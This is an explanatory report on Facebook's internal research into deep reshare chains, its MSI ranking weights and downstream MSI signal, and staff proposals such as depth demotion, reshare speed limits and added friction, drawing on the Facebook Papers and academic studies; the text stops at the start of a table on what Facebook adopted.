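# Facebook's Internal Research on Reshare Chains and the Proposals to Limit Them

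## What is a deep reshare, and why did Facebook's feed favour reshares?

Between 2019 and 2021, Facebook staff found that posts reaching people through chains of reshares were much more likely to be misinformation than other posts. They proposed slowing the spread of these posts or moving them lower in the feed, without judging their content. The company took some of these steps, but only in certain countries and on certain topics.

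The staff belonged to Facebook's integrity team, whose job was to reduce misinformation, hate, violence and similar harms on the platform. Outsiders learned of the work in 2021, when Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, released a large set of internal documents.

### Two meanings of "deep"

A reshare is a post that someone passes on with Facebook's share button. Its depth is the number of steps in the chain from the original post. Suppose Alice posts a rumour about a polling station. Her post has depth zero. Her friend Bob reshares it at depth one, and Carol reshares it from Bob at depth two. A deep reshare is one of depth two or more, such as Carol's. Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an internal note on a test of ranking changes, uses the same threshold and refers to "depth 2+ reshares".

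Researchers who study how posts spread draw all the reshares of one post as a tree, with the original at the root. *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (González-Bailón et al., 2024) describes these trees by their depth and breadth; a wide tree has many reshares at a single level. Depth is different from popularity. If ten thousand people reshare directly from Alice, her post has travelled widely, but every reshare has depth one. Large trees are unusual. In *The Anatomy of Large Facebook Cascades*, a 2013 study at Facebook, Dow, Adamic and Friggeri found that a small fraction of photos accounted for a significant share of all resharing.

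In an April 2019 memo, a Facebook data scientist used the phrase in another sense. He proposed reducing the spread of "deep reshares", meaning reshares seen by someone who is neither a friend nor a follower of the original poster. That definition comes from *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a September 2021 Wall Street Journal article by Hagey and Horwitz.

The two senses often coincide, since Dan probably does not know Alice, but they can differ. Suppose Bob's friend Erin has no connection to Alice. She sees Bob's reshare at depth one, which is shallow by the count but deep in the memo's sense. If Dan happens to be Alice's friend, Carol's reshare reaches him at depth two but is not deep in the memo's sense. A reshare's depth is the same for everyone who sees it, while the connection to the original poster varies from viewer to viewer, so figures measured under one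 definition do not apply directly to the other.

### The change of January 2018

The memo's author wrote that political operatives and publishers were relying more on negativity because of "recent algorithmic changes that favor reshares". He was referring to an overhaul of the News Feed, the personalised list of posts that people see when they open Facebook.

Comments, likes and reshares on Facebook all declined during 2017. The number of posts that people wrote themselves had been falling for years, despite the company's attempts to stop it. A data scientist recalled in a 2020 memo that the teams who investigated "never really figured out why metrics declined", though they came to suspect that video and other professional content had crowded out posts from individuals. According to Hagey and Horwitz, some people inside the company feared that users might eventually leave altogether.

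Publicly, Facebook gave well-being as the reason for the overhaul. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, cited research showing that passive viewing was worse for people than interacting with others, and said he expected time spent on Facebook to fall. In the company's announcement, *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018) wrote that the feed would favour posts from friends and family over public content. To do this, Facebook would predict which posts people might want to interact with their friends about and show those higher up. One sign he listed was that people might want to share the post.

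Internally, Facebook called the new goal meaningful social interactions, or MSI. It was a weighted count of likes, comments, reshares and similar actions. Just Security's *SEC Complaints*, a summary of the complaints Haugen filed with the US securities regulator, gives the formal definition as every interaction between two users in which the initiator and the receiver are different people, which includes a like on a friend's reshare.

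*Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN article by Metz based on the documents, reports that Facebook staff built the first version of the weights in just over a month at the end of 2017. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. They also analysed experiments in which some posts received a few more likes and others a few more comments, and used the results to predict how many additional original posts people would write. So the weights partly reflected what users valued and partly what would get them to post more. A Facebook spokeswoman told CNN that the company had tested several versions before launch and that MSI was no "sea change", because ranking had already taken likes, comments and shares into account.

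The Journal, CNN and CBS News' *Liberals to "Moscow Mitch," conservatives to QAnon* each give slightly different figures for the scale.

| Interaction | Hagey and Horwitz | Metz | CBS News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reaction emoji | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Reshare without text | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 5, or 30 if significant | 15 | 15 |
| Comment or message | 30 if significant | 30 if significant | 15, or 30 with a photo, video or link |
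| Reshare with something added | 30 if significant | 30 if significant | 30 with a photo, video or link |

Metz's figures are probably the best guide to the values at launch, because they come from a December 2017 note that labels them final for the first half of 2018. In that note, "significant" meant having at least five different tokens (roughly, words) or, for shares and messages, a photo or video. The 15 points that CBS News gives for a comment may be the value for one that didn't meet this test. Facebook also kept revising the values. It cut the "angry" reaction from five points to 1.5 in early 2020 and to zero that autumn. According to Merril and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, the five-to-one ratio between reactions and likes dates from 2017, before MSI.

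In all three versions of the scale, Bob earns the chain five points by pressing the share button, as much as five likes. If Carol adds a sentence of her own, her reshare is worth 30 points in the first two, whether the sentence is friendly or angry.

Facebook then adjusted the points for how close the two people were. It could multiply the points by 0.5 if their only connection was a shared group and by 0.3 if they were strangers. A significant comment from a stranger thus came to 30 × 0.3 = 9 points, nine times as many as an undiscounted like.

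This adjustment did less to restrain long chains than one might expect, because it concerned the people interacting with each other. When Dan comments on Carol's reshare, the interaction is between Dan and Carol, who are friends, even though the rumour came from somebody Dan has never met. A stranger's post can therefore travel a long way through reshares between friends. Users seem to have noticed some of this themselves. In Facebook's surveys, many placed little value on having their own posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as something between the sharer and the sharer's friends.

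### How downstream MSI worked

MSI was a count of things that had already happened. To put a feed in order, Facebook had to predict them. Each time a user refreshed the page, the system combined many weighted factors into one score for every post in that user's feed and sorted the posts by score, as The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* explains. One of the factors was downstream MSI. Hagey and Horwitz describe it as a boost for posts that people were likely to share or comment on as the posts passed down the reshare chain. In outline, with Carol about to look at her feed, it worked like this:

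1. The system gathers the posts that Carol could see, Bob's reshare of the rumour among them.
2. It predicts what Carol herself will do with each post, such as liking it, commenting on it or sharing it.
3. For downstream MSI it makes a further prediction, about people beyond Carol. If she passes the rumour on, how likely are Dan and those after him to comment on it or share it again?
4. That prediction raises the score of Bob's reshare in Carol's feed, and so its place on her screen.
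5. If Carol does reshare the rumour, the system runs the same calculation for Dan.

The third step lifted posts that were likely to travel far. Carol might be equally interested in a photo of Bob's new kitchen and the rumour about the polling station. Nobody past Carol cares about the kitchen, but the rumour would start an argument among Dan's friends. The rumour therefore ranks higher in Carol's feed because of people she may not know. That makes her more likely to notice it and pass it on, which helps the predicted spread come true.

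Depth is the number of reshares between a post and the original. Downstream MSI predicts how far a post will spread, so it can favour Alice's original post before anyone has reshared it. The Big Levers note listed demoting deep reshares and removing the downstream model from ranking as two separate measures. By then Facebook had already stopped using the model to rank civic and health posts.

### What the company got from the change

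Facebook's tests in August 2018 showed that the overhaul had slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. Hagey and Horwitz report that time spent declined, as Zuckerberg had said it would, but an internal note from November 2019 that Metz quotes lists time spent viewing the News Feed among the gains. By early 2019, the ranking team had concluded that pursuing MSI was no longer an effective way to increase visits.

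A Facebook researcher wrote in a December 2019 report, described by CBS News, that users of the resulting feed were twice as likely to see content that others had reshared as content from pages they had chosen to follow. That is an odd outcome for a change meant to bring people closer to what their friends had to say, although a friend's reshare formally counts as a post from a friend.

In 2018 Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that its most divisive articles now did best. European political parties told Facebook's researchers much the same, and blamed the emphasis on "reshareability". One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had raised the negative share of its posts from half to 80%. These sources all had a stake in how the feed worked, and BuzzFeed in particular had lost traffic. But the Polish team's account was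 unflattering to itself, and the researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Spain, Taiwan and India.

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms linked to AI systems, lists the adoption of MSI as Incident 164, under a title alleging that it boosted misinformation. The entry's only source is The Wall Street Journal's article, so it adds no new evidence.

### Sharing to several groups at once

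Facebook also had a tool for sharing a post to several groups at once, which staff called the multi-group picker. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, lists an internal note on whether the picker is "spammy" and how much spammy posting was contributing to MSI.

### The Facebook Papers as a source

Nearly everything known about this work comes from documents that Haugen copied before she left Facebook in May 2021. Her lawyers disclosed them to the Securities and Exchange Commission and gave Congress redacted copies. The Wall Street Journal began publishing articles based on them in September 2021. A consortium of 17 American news organisations then obtained the redacted versions, and access later widened to about 300 mostly Western journalists, according to Gizmodo's *We're Making the Facebook Papers Public. Here's Why and How*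 (2021).

*Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues, puts the size of the leak at more than 1,300 documents. CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint* refers to tens of thousands, which may be a count of pages or images.

Gizmodo, a technology news site, published part of the collection in batches between April 2022 and June 2023, after outside experts helped review and redact it. The batch on ranking has 37 files, including the Big Levers note and one called "Max Reshare Depth Experiment". Gizmodo held back two of the five notes in the main series on MSI because they contained sensitive information about the company. Since October 2023, Harvard's Public Interest Tech Lab has run a searchable archive that is open to anyone with a free account. GIJN's *Introducing FBarchive* describes the archive as holding more than 800 documents. Even so, most readers know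 many of the memos only through a journalist's summary and a few quoted lines.

The documents also differ in how reliable they are. In Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*, a former integrity employee said that most of them are posts and comment threads from Workplace, the company's internal version of Facebook, where anyone could write about anything. Some authors knew the subject well and others had little to do with it, and because names and job titles are blacked out, a reader often cannot tell which is which. This is a stronger reason to doubt stray remarks in comment threads than notes in which a team describes an experiment it is running or announces a change it has made to the feed.

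## What did Facebook's researchers find about deep reshares?

The best-known figures come from a 2019 study by Facebook's researchers. Kantrowitz (2021) reported on it in *The Case To Reform The Share Button, According To Facebook's Own Research*, an article in his newsletter, Big Technology. The trade publication Social Media Today quotes the main numbers from his article.

The researchers found that a post that reached people as a share of a share (a reshare at depth two) was four times as likely to be misinformation as the typical photo or link on Facebook. After a few more shares, it was five to ten times as likely. In India, deep reshares were twenty times as likely to be misinformation. *Internal docs* (Kantrowitz, 2021), a short notice of the same story, gives the fourfold figure for users in the United States.

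The study also looked at how far down the reshare chain people saw misinformation. After two reshares, the chain accounted for 38% of views of misinformation in links and 65% in photos. The researchers compared this with all content from Pages, the public profiles that publishers, businesses and celebrities use, which got about 20% of its views after two or more reshares.

The fourfold ratio concerns the chance that a deep reshare is misinformation, while the 38% is the chance that a person seeing a misinformation link was at least two reshares from the original. A high value for one doesn't guarantee a high value for the other.

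### What the ratios imply for the feed as a whole

How much misinformation a ratio of four or ten implies depends on how common misinformation was to begin with, and Social Media Today's account gives no base rate. Suppose, for illustration, that 0.1% of all link and photo views are views of misinformation. At a depth where the risk is ten times as high, the rate would be 1%, so 99% of views would not be of misinformation. Even at the Indian ratio of twenty, 98% would not be. Depth is therefore a poor guide to whether any single post is misinformation, and removing posts on that ground alone would be hard to defend. Moving them lower in the feed is milder, but it would also mostly affect posts that are not misinformation.

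A second illustration gives a rough idea of how much of the feed such a step would touch. By Bayes' rule, the two kinds of figure are connected:

risk among deep views ÷ risk among all views = deep share of misinformation views ÷ deep share of all views

Given a fourfold risk and a deep share of 38% for misinformation links, the deep share of all link views is 0.38 ÷ 4, or about 9.5%. At the assumed base rate of 0.1%, a million link views would include 1,000 views of misinformation. About 95,000 of the million views would be deep, including 380 of the misinformation views. A rule that hid every deep link would thus prevent 38% of misinformation link views, but it would hide about 250 link views for each one it prevented.

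This estimate is rough because the fourfold figure combines links and photos, while the 38% covers links alone. The same calculation with the photo figure gives 0.65 ÷ 4, or about 16%, so the deep share for links and photos together should lie between the link and photo estimates. It would be lower if the fourfold risk applied only to depth two, since the risk is greater further down the chain.

Both results are below the 20% for Page content, which is odd, since Kantrowitz presents that number as a sign that Pages do not depend on deep reshares. This may be because an ordinary feed contains many photos that friends posted themselves and nobody reshared. Page content could then depend on deep reshares more than the average post does, but much less than misinformation does. The figures may also come from different samples.

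### What counted as misinformation

Social Media Today's account does not explain how the researchers decided which posts were misinformation. Facebook's two main ways of finding it at scale were ratings by third-party fact-checkers and classifiers, which are software trained to recognise a type of content. Either method could have produced the 2019 figures. Facebook's Big Levers note cited their patchy coverage in at-risk countries (those where the company saw a high risk of violence or unrest) as a reason to prefer measures that ignore content.

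Missing some false posts does not necessarily change the ratio. If fact-checkers miss half of them at every depth, both rates fall by half and the ratio stays at four. But the ratio is distorted if a post's chance of being checked depends on how it spreads, which it probably does. González-Bailón et al. note that Facebook chose posts for its fact-checkers using signals that are likely to be correlated with reach. A false rumour that only a dozen people saw would then be less likely to be counted than one that had passed through a long chain of reshares. This would make misinformation look more dependent on resharing than it is.

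Facebook also demoted posts once fact-checkers had rated them false, which should have had the opposite effect by cutting some chains short. But González-Bailón et al. found that most resharing happens within 24 hours, so a rating that took longer would have made little difference.

In a comment under the Big Levers note, a Facebook employee pointed out that the linked data on reshare depth, misinformation and inflammatory content covered only the US. The employee asked whether there were figures for at-risk countries or whether staff should expect the same pattern there. A colleague linked to "some analysis" for India and Indonesia and said the planned experiment would provide more robust data.

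### False news on Twitter

A year before the internal study, outside researchers had found something similar on Twitter. In *The Spread of True and False News Online* (2018), Vosoughi, Roy and Aral reported that false news travelled deeper and faster than true news. Twitter's data linked every retweet to the original tweet rather than to the retweet the user had actually seen, so the researchers had to infer the steps in between from the timing and from who followed whom.

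Another difficulty is that large cascades tend to be deep. Suppose people are slightly more willing to pass on a rumour than an accurate report. The rumour collects more reshares and so has more chances to form a long chain, even if the two posts spread in exactly the same way. Juul and Ugander, in *Comparing Information Diffusion Mechanisms by Matching on Cascade Size* (2021), controlled for this by comparing only cascades of equal size. Most of the structural differences between true and false news disappeared.

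If the same were true of Facebook, people at the end of a long chain would still be more likely to see misinformation, so the internal ratios would remain valid. But depth would have no special significance, and a simple count of reshares might be just as good a warning sign.

### Facebook during the 2020 election

González-Bailón et al. had the data to check this on Facebook itself. Their study was a collaboration between academics and the company, which was called Meta by the time of publication. Meta's staff prepared the data and ran much of the analysis. The company paid the research costs but did not pay the academics. Two of the academics had the final say over the text.

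The data cover about a billion posts that American adults reshared at least once between July 2020 and February 2021. For privacy reasons, the researchers could study the individual trees only for the 12.1 million posts with at least 100 reshares. These were 1.2% of the posts but received 54.5% of the views. Aggregate figures for the smaller trees showed the same general patterns.

Facebook records whose share button a person pressed, so the researchers did not have to guess at the chains, as earlier researchers studying Twitter had. But the record still misses some links. If Carol copies the text of the rumour into a new post, she starts a new tree at depth zero. If she clicks through to Alice's original and shares it from there, her reshare has depth one, even though she found it through Bob.

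Posts counted as misinformation in the study if a fact-checker had rated them false. These posts produced about 114,000 large trees, or 0.9% of the total. The table shows medians from three of the comparisons, with breadth measured at each tree's widest level. The values for false posts differ slightly between the first and last comparisons because each comparison uses trees matched for size.

| Comparison | Type of post | Median depth | Median breadth |
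|---|---|---|---|
| False posts and all posts | Rated false | 11 | 53 |
| | All posts | 5 | 132 |
| Where the post began | User's profile | 9 | 59 |
| | Page | 4 | 145 |
| Fact-checked posts only | Rated false | 10 | 45 |
| | Rated true | 11 | 44 |

The first comparison supports Facebook's researchers. Misinformation had longer and narrower chains than other posts with the same number of reshares, so size does not explain the difference. Contrary to the Twitter result, misinformation also gained reshares more slowly than other content, but it reached any given depth about twice as fast.

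The academics measured depth differently from Facebook's staff, however. Their study defined a tree's depth as the length of its longest chain, while the internal study counted views at each depth. A post can have a chain of eleven steps even if most of its viewers saw the original, so a median depth of 11 neither confirms nor contradicts the 38% and 65% figures.

The last comparison fits less well with the idea that depth is a sign of falsehood. Posts that fact-checkers rated true had chains at least as long as those they rated false. This result is tentative, because only about 2,200 large trees had a "true" rating and fact-checkers do not pick posts at random. But Juul and Ugander also compared true and false news, and found little difference between trees of equal size. The large gap on Facebook appears in the comparison with posts in general, many of which nobody would think of checking.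 Long chains may be typical of disputed claims, whether true or false.

Depth can still help a company reduce misinformation, because fact-checkers rated far more of the large trees false than true. However, a limit on depth would hold back some true but contested reports, such as an eyewitness account that the authorities deny.

### Why misinformation spread from user to user

Part of the explanation is who posted the content. Users started 89% of the large misinformation trees, whereas Pages started more than half of all large trees. The median American user had 273 friends, and Facebook capped friends at 5,000. Pages had no such limit on followers, and CNN's had about 40 million. A Page's post can therefore collect hundreds of reshares in a single step. A post by someone like Alice has to spread from friends to friends of friends to collect that many, whatever it contains.

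González-Bailón et al. found that misinformation was still associated with deeper reshare chains after they controlled for origin, topic, and the age and politics of the people resharing.

Users posted much of the misinformation even though Pages could reach more people. González-Bailón et al. think the simplest explanation is Facebook's own rules, which gave Pages more reason than users to avoid posting it. If a Page received two strikes for misinformation within 90 days, Facebook showed its later posts to fewer people. The threshold for Groups was three strikes. Individual users did not face comparable penalties until May 2021. David Lazer, one of the study's lead authors, told Northeastern University's news service that if he had shared misinformation, "nothing would happen".

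This also matters for the 2019 figures, because the penalties for repeat offenders dated from August 2018. Facebook's researchers were probably measuring a feed where the company had already discouraged misinformation from spreading by the broad route. The difference between photos and links would fit this account, since most posts by users contain no link. But the account remains a conjecture, because the rule stayed the same throughout the period González-Bailón et al. studied, so they could not compare behaviour with and without it. They suggest checking whether the long, narrow chains became less common after May 2021. If they did, the connection between depth and misinformation would be partly a result of one policy, and a ratio measured in 2019 might not hold today.

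The ranking system also makes the depth of a chain harder to interpret, because where downstream MSI applied, depth reflected both users' choices and Facebook's predictions about those choices. In *Beyond the Share Button*, a study of sharing and visibility on Facebook, Giglietto and Marino (2026) still describe the relationship between exposure and sharing as "only partially understood".

### Cause or marker?

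Resharing does not make a post false. Alice's rumour about the polling station was as wrong when she posted it as when Dan read it, so in this sense depth is only a marker of risk. Demoting deep reshares could still work if they continued to be riskier than other posts after the company began acting on depth. Depth is also a direct cause of exposure, because Carol cannot pass Bob's reshare on to Dan if she never sees it.

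How much exposure a limit would prevent depends on how people respond to it. González-Bailón et al. estimate that about 1% of users accounted for most reshares of misinformation. Such committed users might copy the text into a new post, which would reset the depth to zero, or they might give up if their posts stopped reaching anyone. Data on how posts spread under the existing rules cannot show which they would do.

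A limit on depth would also do less to stop misinformation that spreads widely in a few steps. Users posted far more misinformation than Pages did, but among the large misinformation trees, 10.6% of those that began on Pages reached 100,000 views, compared with 2.7% of those that began with users. A false post from a Page could reach an audience of that size without a long reshare chain.

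## What changes did employees propose, and what did tests show?

Facebook's staff proposed interrupting the chain from Alice to Dan at several points. Some measures changed what Dan saw, and others changed how easily he could pass it on. One targeted Pages that could reach a large audience without any chain. The figures for these measures include both forecasts that staff made before a change and results from tests or launches.

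### Demoting deep reshares

The data scientist who wrote the April 2019 memo worried that harmful posts often went viral before Facebook could catch them. Under his proposal, Dan's feed would rank Carol's reshare of Alice's post lower, because Dan doesn't know Alice. If Dan scrolled down to it, he could still share it as before. The data scientist predicted that the change would reduce misinformation on civic topics, such as politics and elections, by about a quarter in links and a half in photos.

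The forecast is plausible, given how much misinformation people saw far down the chain. In the 2019 study, views deep in the reshare chain made up 38% of misinformation views for links and 65% for photos. To prevent a quarter of all misinformation views for links, Facebook would have to prevent about two-thirds of the deep ones (0.25 ÷ 0.38). To prevent half of those for photos, it would have to prevent about three-quarters of the deep ones (0.50 ÷ 0.65). Both reductions would require a strong demotion. This check is rough because the memo defined "deep" differently and its forecast covered only civic topics.

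In 2019, Facebook tested a restriction on reshares more than two steps from the original poster. According to USA TODAY, staff reported "significant wins" on several kinds of harm and no effect on daily users, time spent or sessions (separate visits to Facebook). They also warned that the change conflicted with the company's goals for meaningful social interactions (MSI).

A change can lower MSI, the company's main metric, without reducing how much people use Facebook. If Dan doesn't see Carol's reshare, he will probably read something else and stay just as long, but Facebook loses the five points for his plain reshare, or the 30 for a long comment to Carol.

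The file called "Max Reshare Depth Experiment" may describe this test. However, the one-line description in Gizmodo's list that seems to belong to this file, judging by its position, is of an experiment on how resharing counts towards MSI. That experiment could have changed the metric and not anyone's feed.

When Facebook used the demotion in Myanmar, photo misinformation fell by nearly 50%, close to the memo's forecast for photos. However, Hagey and Horwitz report that Facebook was already reducing the role of downstream MSI there by April 2020. If the two measures overlapped, the demotion may not explain the whole drop. A Facebook employee commented under the Big Levers note that depth demotions in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia had been effective against inflammatory content, but gave no figure. Unless staff kept a comparison group in each country, it would be hard to separate the effect of the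 demotion from the course of the crisis.

### Slowing posts that move fast

The reshare speed limit described in the Big Levers note would slow content that was "moving quickly down the reshare chain". If Bob and Carol each shared the rumour within minutes of seeing it, Dan would see it later or be less likely to see it at all. Facebook staff did not explain how they would slow the content.

A delay gives fact-checkers more time to rate a post before it spreads further. Their ratings could take hours or days, according to *Time*. If each step in the chain takes two hours and a rating arrives after twelve, the rumour has already gone through six reshares. If each step takes four hours, it has gone through only three, and the demotion that follows a "false" rating can still prevent much of the spread.

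How well a limit on speed worked would depend largely on how Facebook measured it. In the data from the 2020 election, false posts gained reshares slowly, but their reshare chains lengthened quickly. A limit on reshares per hour would therefore mostly hold back popular posts that were not misinformation. A limit on the number of steps added to a chain per hour would work better, and the note's wording suggests that staff had this in mind. They described the effects on misinformation and viral inflammatory content as "proven" and linked to their evidence, but the note contains no figures for these effects.

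### Removing downstream MSI

Removing downstream MSI would affect the chain earlier. In Carol's feed, the rumour would lose its advantage over the photo of Bob's kitchen. It would also lose that advantage in Bob's feed, where Alice's original post first appears.

Staff expected this to cut misinformation on civic and health topics by 15% to 38%. Early tests also suggested a reduction, but Hagey and Horwitz do not give its size. According to an article in Tech Policy Press, people had fewer negative experiences, such as seeing misinformation or graphic content, when Facebook removed some of its engagement incentives. That finding covers several changes to ranking, so it is weak evidence about the effect of downstream MSI alone.

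The civic and health version is not fully content-neutral, because software has to identify which posts are about those topics. If the software does not classify Alice's rumour as civic, the rumour keeps its boost. This was a problem in many at-risk countries, where Facebook's civic classifier had low coverage. The staff behind the Big Levers experiment therefore wanted to try removing the model for all content.

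### Making posts harder to share

Another approach was to add friction, making posts take more effort to reshare. The most drastic version was removing the share button. A Wall Street Journal podcast reported that a senior data scientist had pitched this to News Feed executives, with supporting data, as a solution to all of Facebook's integrity problems. The Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group, quotes the podcast in *To: Mark Zuckerberg*, an open letter it wrote after Haugen's Senate testimony in October 2021.

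In one test outside the United States, Facebook removed the share button together with the section for reactions and comments. Later views of misinformation fell by 34%, and views of graphic violence by 35%. The test cannot show how much of either drop came from removing the share button. Reactions and comments also help a post rise in the feed, so removing them could reduce its spread even if people could still share it.

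Haugen made a more general case for "selective friction" in her evidence to the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on the draft Online Safety Bill (2021). She argued that such measures would make Facebook safer in every language without relying on AI to find bad content. For example, she suggested requiring groups above a certain size, perhaps 10,000 members, to supply their own moderators. If they had to approve every post, moderators would delay the rumour before it reached a large group, whether Alice posted it there or Dan reshared it.

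### Pages that repost viral content

A limit on reshare depth would do little about a Page that copies Alice's rumour into a new post. Facebook staff used the term "manufactured virality" for building an audience by reposting material that had already gone viral elsewhere.

Their main example was Politics WatchDog, a Page that posted a doctored video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, in May 2019. Someone had slowed the footage to 75% of its original speed, which made her seem drunk. Time reports that the video got more than 3 million views and 48,000 shares on that Page alone. Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist who worked on the problem, told the magazine that Russia's Internet Research Agency and profit-seeking troll farms in the Balkans had built audiences in the same way.

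According to the staff's figures, Pages of this kind accounted for 64% of views of misinformation from Pages but only 19% of all Page views. A view of one of their posts was therefore 0.64 ÷ 0.19, or about 3.4 times, as likely to be a view of misinformation as the average Page view. Compared with views of all other Pages, the ratio was higher still:

(0.64 ÷ 0.19) ÷ (0.36 ÷ 0.81) ≈ 7.6

In April 2020, staff proposed demoting these Pages. If the demotion halved their views and nothing replaced the lost ones, misinformation views from Pages would fall by 32% and total Page views would fall by 9.5%. A rough estimate from the 2019 figures suggests that hiding every deep link would involve a similar trade-off. The two measures would catch different posts, so Facebook could have gained from using both.

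The staff predicted that people would log in and give likes as often as before, although some researchers thought that MSI might fall. The staff also argued that the measure would not restrict speech, because it affected only unoriginal content. They pointed out that Facebook already had a policy against manufactured virality but did not enforce it consistently.

The staff acknowledged that they needed more research on how much the demotion would reduce harm. Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, later told Time that researchers had pursued the idea and that initial results "didn't demonstrate a significant impact". He gave no numbers, so it is unclear whether the researchers found a small effect or had too little data to detect one. The effect could have been small even though misinformation was highly concentrated, because the people running these Pages could open new ones or change what they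 posted.

### The Big Levers experiment

A note dated 6 March describes a plan for the Big Levers experiment, which would directly compare the depth demotion, the speed limit and the removal of downstream MSI. The year is probably 2021, because the note refers to the civic and health change of spring 2020 as already in place.

The Facebook team behind it worked on societal violence and wanted measures for crises that had high recall, meaning they would reach a large share of the harmful posts even if they also affected many harmless ones. In their experience, measures that ignored content had the highest recall against posts that could lead to violence. They also thought such measures were easier to defend than judgements about individual posts.

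The experiment was to run for one month in most of the top-tier at-risk countries, excluding the United States. Three test groups would together contain 3% of users, and a control group 1%. Staff planned to compare the groups on inflammatory content, misinformation, "essential content", MSI and sessions. The published note contains no results, and no title in the list by Cameron and colleagues indicates a later report of them.

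The team hoped to learn which measure "or combination" of measures worked best. If each test group received only one measure, the team could not learn which combination worked best. Testing every combination of three measures, including none, takes eight groups (2 × 2 × 2).

Small experiments of this kind are also poor at measuring effects that build up along a chain. If each test group contains 1% of users, chosen independently, the chance that Bob, Carol and Dan are all in the group without downstream MSI is 0.01³, or one in a million. The people before and after Dan in the chain almost always have ordinary feeds.

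Suppose a measure makes each person 20% less likely to pass a post on. An experiment on scattered users would show a reduction of about 20%. If Facebook applied the measure to everyone, 0.8³, or about 51%, of the usual spread would remain after three steps. The experiment would therefore understate the benefit, unless people found ways around the measure once it applied to everyone.

### Demotion compared with a cap on the button

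In its open letter, the Center for Humane Technology asked Facebook to allow at most two levels of sharing per post. After that, the share button would disappear, and users would have to copy and paste the post to pass it on. Facebook's internal tests of depth mostly concerned demotion, which lowers a post's ranking in the feed instead of removing the share button, although the Center presented its cap as a change supported by Facebook's own research.

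| Person | What they could see | With demotion from depth two | With a cap of two reshares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | Alice's post, depth 0 | No change | No change |
| Carol | Bob's reshare, depth 1 | No change | No change |
| Dan | Carol's reshare, depth 2 | Lower in his feed, but he can reshare it | Usual place in his feed, but no share button |
| Dan's friends | Dan's reshare, depth 3 | Lower in their feeds | Nothing, unless Dan copies the post |

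Demotion makes Dan less likely to see the rumour. The cap does not affect whether he sees it and only stops him from sharing it with one click. In the 2019 study, 38% of views of misinformation links were deep in reshare chains. A cap would prevent a smaller percentage, because some of those views were at exactly depth two, where it changes nothing. Dan can also paste the text into a new post, which allows two more levels of sharing.

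The Center hoped that a post would reach a few hundred people after two reshares instead of millions. That might be true of many posts by ordinary users, but the largest Pages could still reach millions of followers before anyone reshared their posts.

The cap does have the advantage of being visible. Dan would notice the missing button and might hesitate before copying the post. He would probably never know if Facebook demoted the post instead.

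### An experiment with no reshares at all

*Reshares on Social Media Amplify Political News* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) tested a much stronger change, removing all reshared posts from the feeds of a random set of consenting American users for three months around the 2020 election. Carol would not have seen Bob's reshare, even though it was only at depth one.

The experiment was part of the same collaboration with Meta as the study of misinformation by González-Bailón et al. Michael Wagner, the academic the project appointed to assess its rigour, judged the studies careful and transparent but said that Meta's control of the agenda had affected the researchers' independence.

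Published accounts give different sample sizes, perhaps because they count people at different stages of the study. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, reports that 193,880 people consented, or 1.3% of those who saw the invitation. Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023) reports that 23,000 people had feeds without reshares. The R Street Institute's *How Much Do Re-shares on Social Media Change Beliefs or Opinions?* gives a figure of 7,730 full respondents.

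Without reshares, participants saw substantially less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources. They also reacted less and clicked less, including on partisan news. A content-neutral change does not always have this effect on untrustworthy sources. In a parallel experiment that Iyer also summarises, putting the feed in chronological order raised the share of content from such sources by more than two-thirds.

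Other posts replaced the reshares. The share of the feed that came from friends fell by 10 percentage points, while the share from Groups rose by 8 points and the share from Pages by 2. A platform-wide limit could therefore shift attention towards Groups, which Haugen considers a major channel for extreme content.

Participants whose feeds had no reshares also spent about 5% less time on Facebook than those with ordinary feeds. They spent 64% more time there each day than the average American user, compared with 73% more for those with ordinary feeds (1.64 ÷ 1.73 ≈ 0.95). The smaller restriction that Facebook tested in 2019 did not reduce time spent, but it left most reshares between friends in place.

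Removing all reshares takes away reliable news as well as falsehoods, and participants without reshares also knew less about recent news. Guess and colleagues found a clear decline within their sample but were less certain that it would apply to all users. When they weighted the results to represent Facebook's wider American population, the difference was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

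Contrary to the researchers' expectations, three months without reshares had no significant effect on polarisation or any other political attitude they measured, including trust in the media, belief in the legitimacy of the election and support for political violence. This counts against the idea that removing reshares for that long would noticeably change a person's politics. It is less of an objection to the proposals from Facebook's staff, who mainly wanted to reduce how often people saw misinformation and inflammatory posts.

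The experiment cannot show what would happen if reshares were limited for everyone. It changed the feeds of individual participants, while most of their friends continued to see reshares and pass them on. Political parties and publishers also had no reason to change their posts. If a general limit made outrage less rewarding, they might post differently, which could affect even people who never reshare.

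Removing every reshare also differs from limiting only deep ones. According to a George Washington University summary of *Reshares on social media amplify political news*, most reshared content does not go viral. A depth limit would therefore have kept much of the content that participants lost, and it might have reduced their news knowledge less.

The timing was also unusual because Facebook had introduced emergency measures for the election. Nick Clegg, then one of its vice-presidents, said in an interview quoted by Media Matters that the company kept the vast majority of them until the inauguration in January 2021. R Street dates the experiment from 24 September to 23 December 2020, so it ended while most of the measures were still in place. If the measures were already keeping some harmful posts out of both groups' feeds, removing reshares would have made less difference than in normal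 times.

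## What did Facebook adopt or refuse, and how was the decision disputed?

Facebook limited each measure it adopted to certain topics or countries. Mark Zuckerberg declined to remove downstream MSI, the signal that favoured posts likely to spread down the reshare chain, from the ranking of all posts. That recorded refusal is narrower than critics' claim that the company rejected its own researchers' advice. No known document records a formal veto of the depth demotion.

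| Measure | What Facebook did | Known reason for going no further |
|---|---|---|
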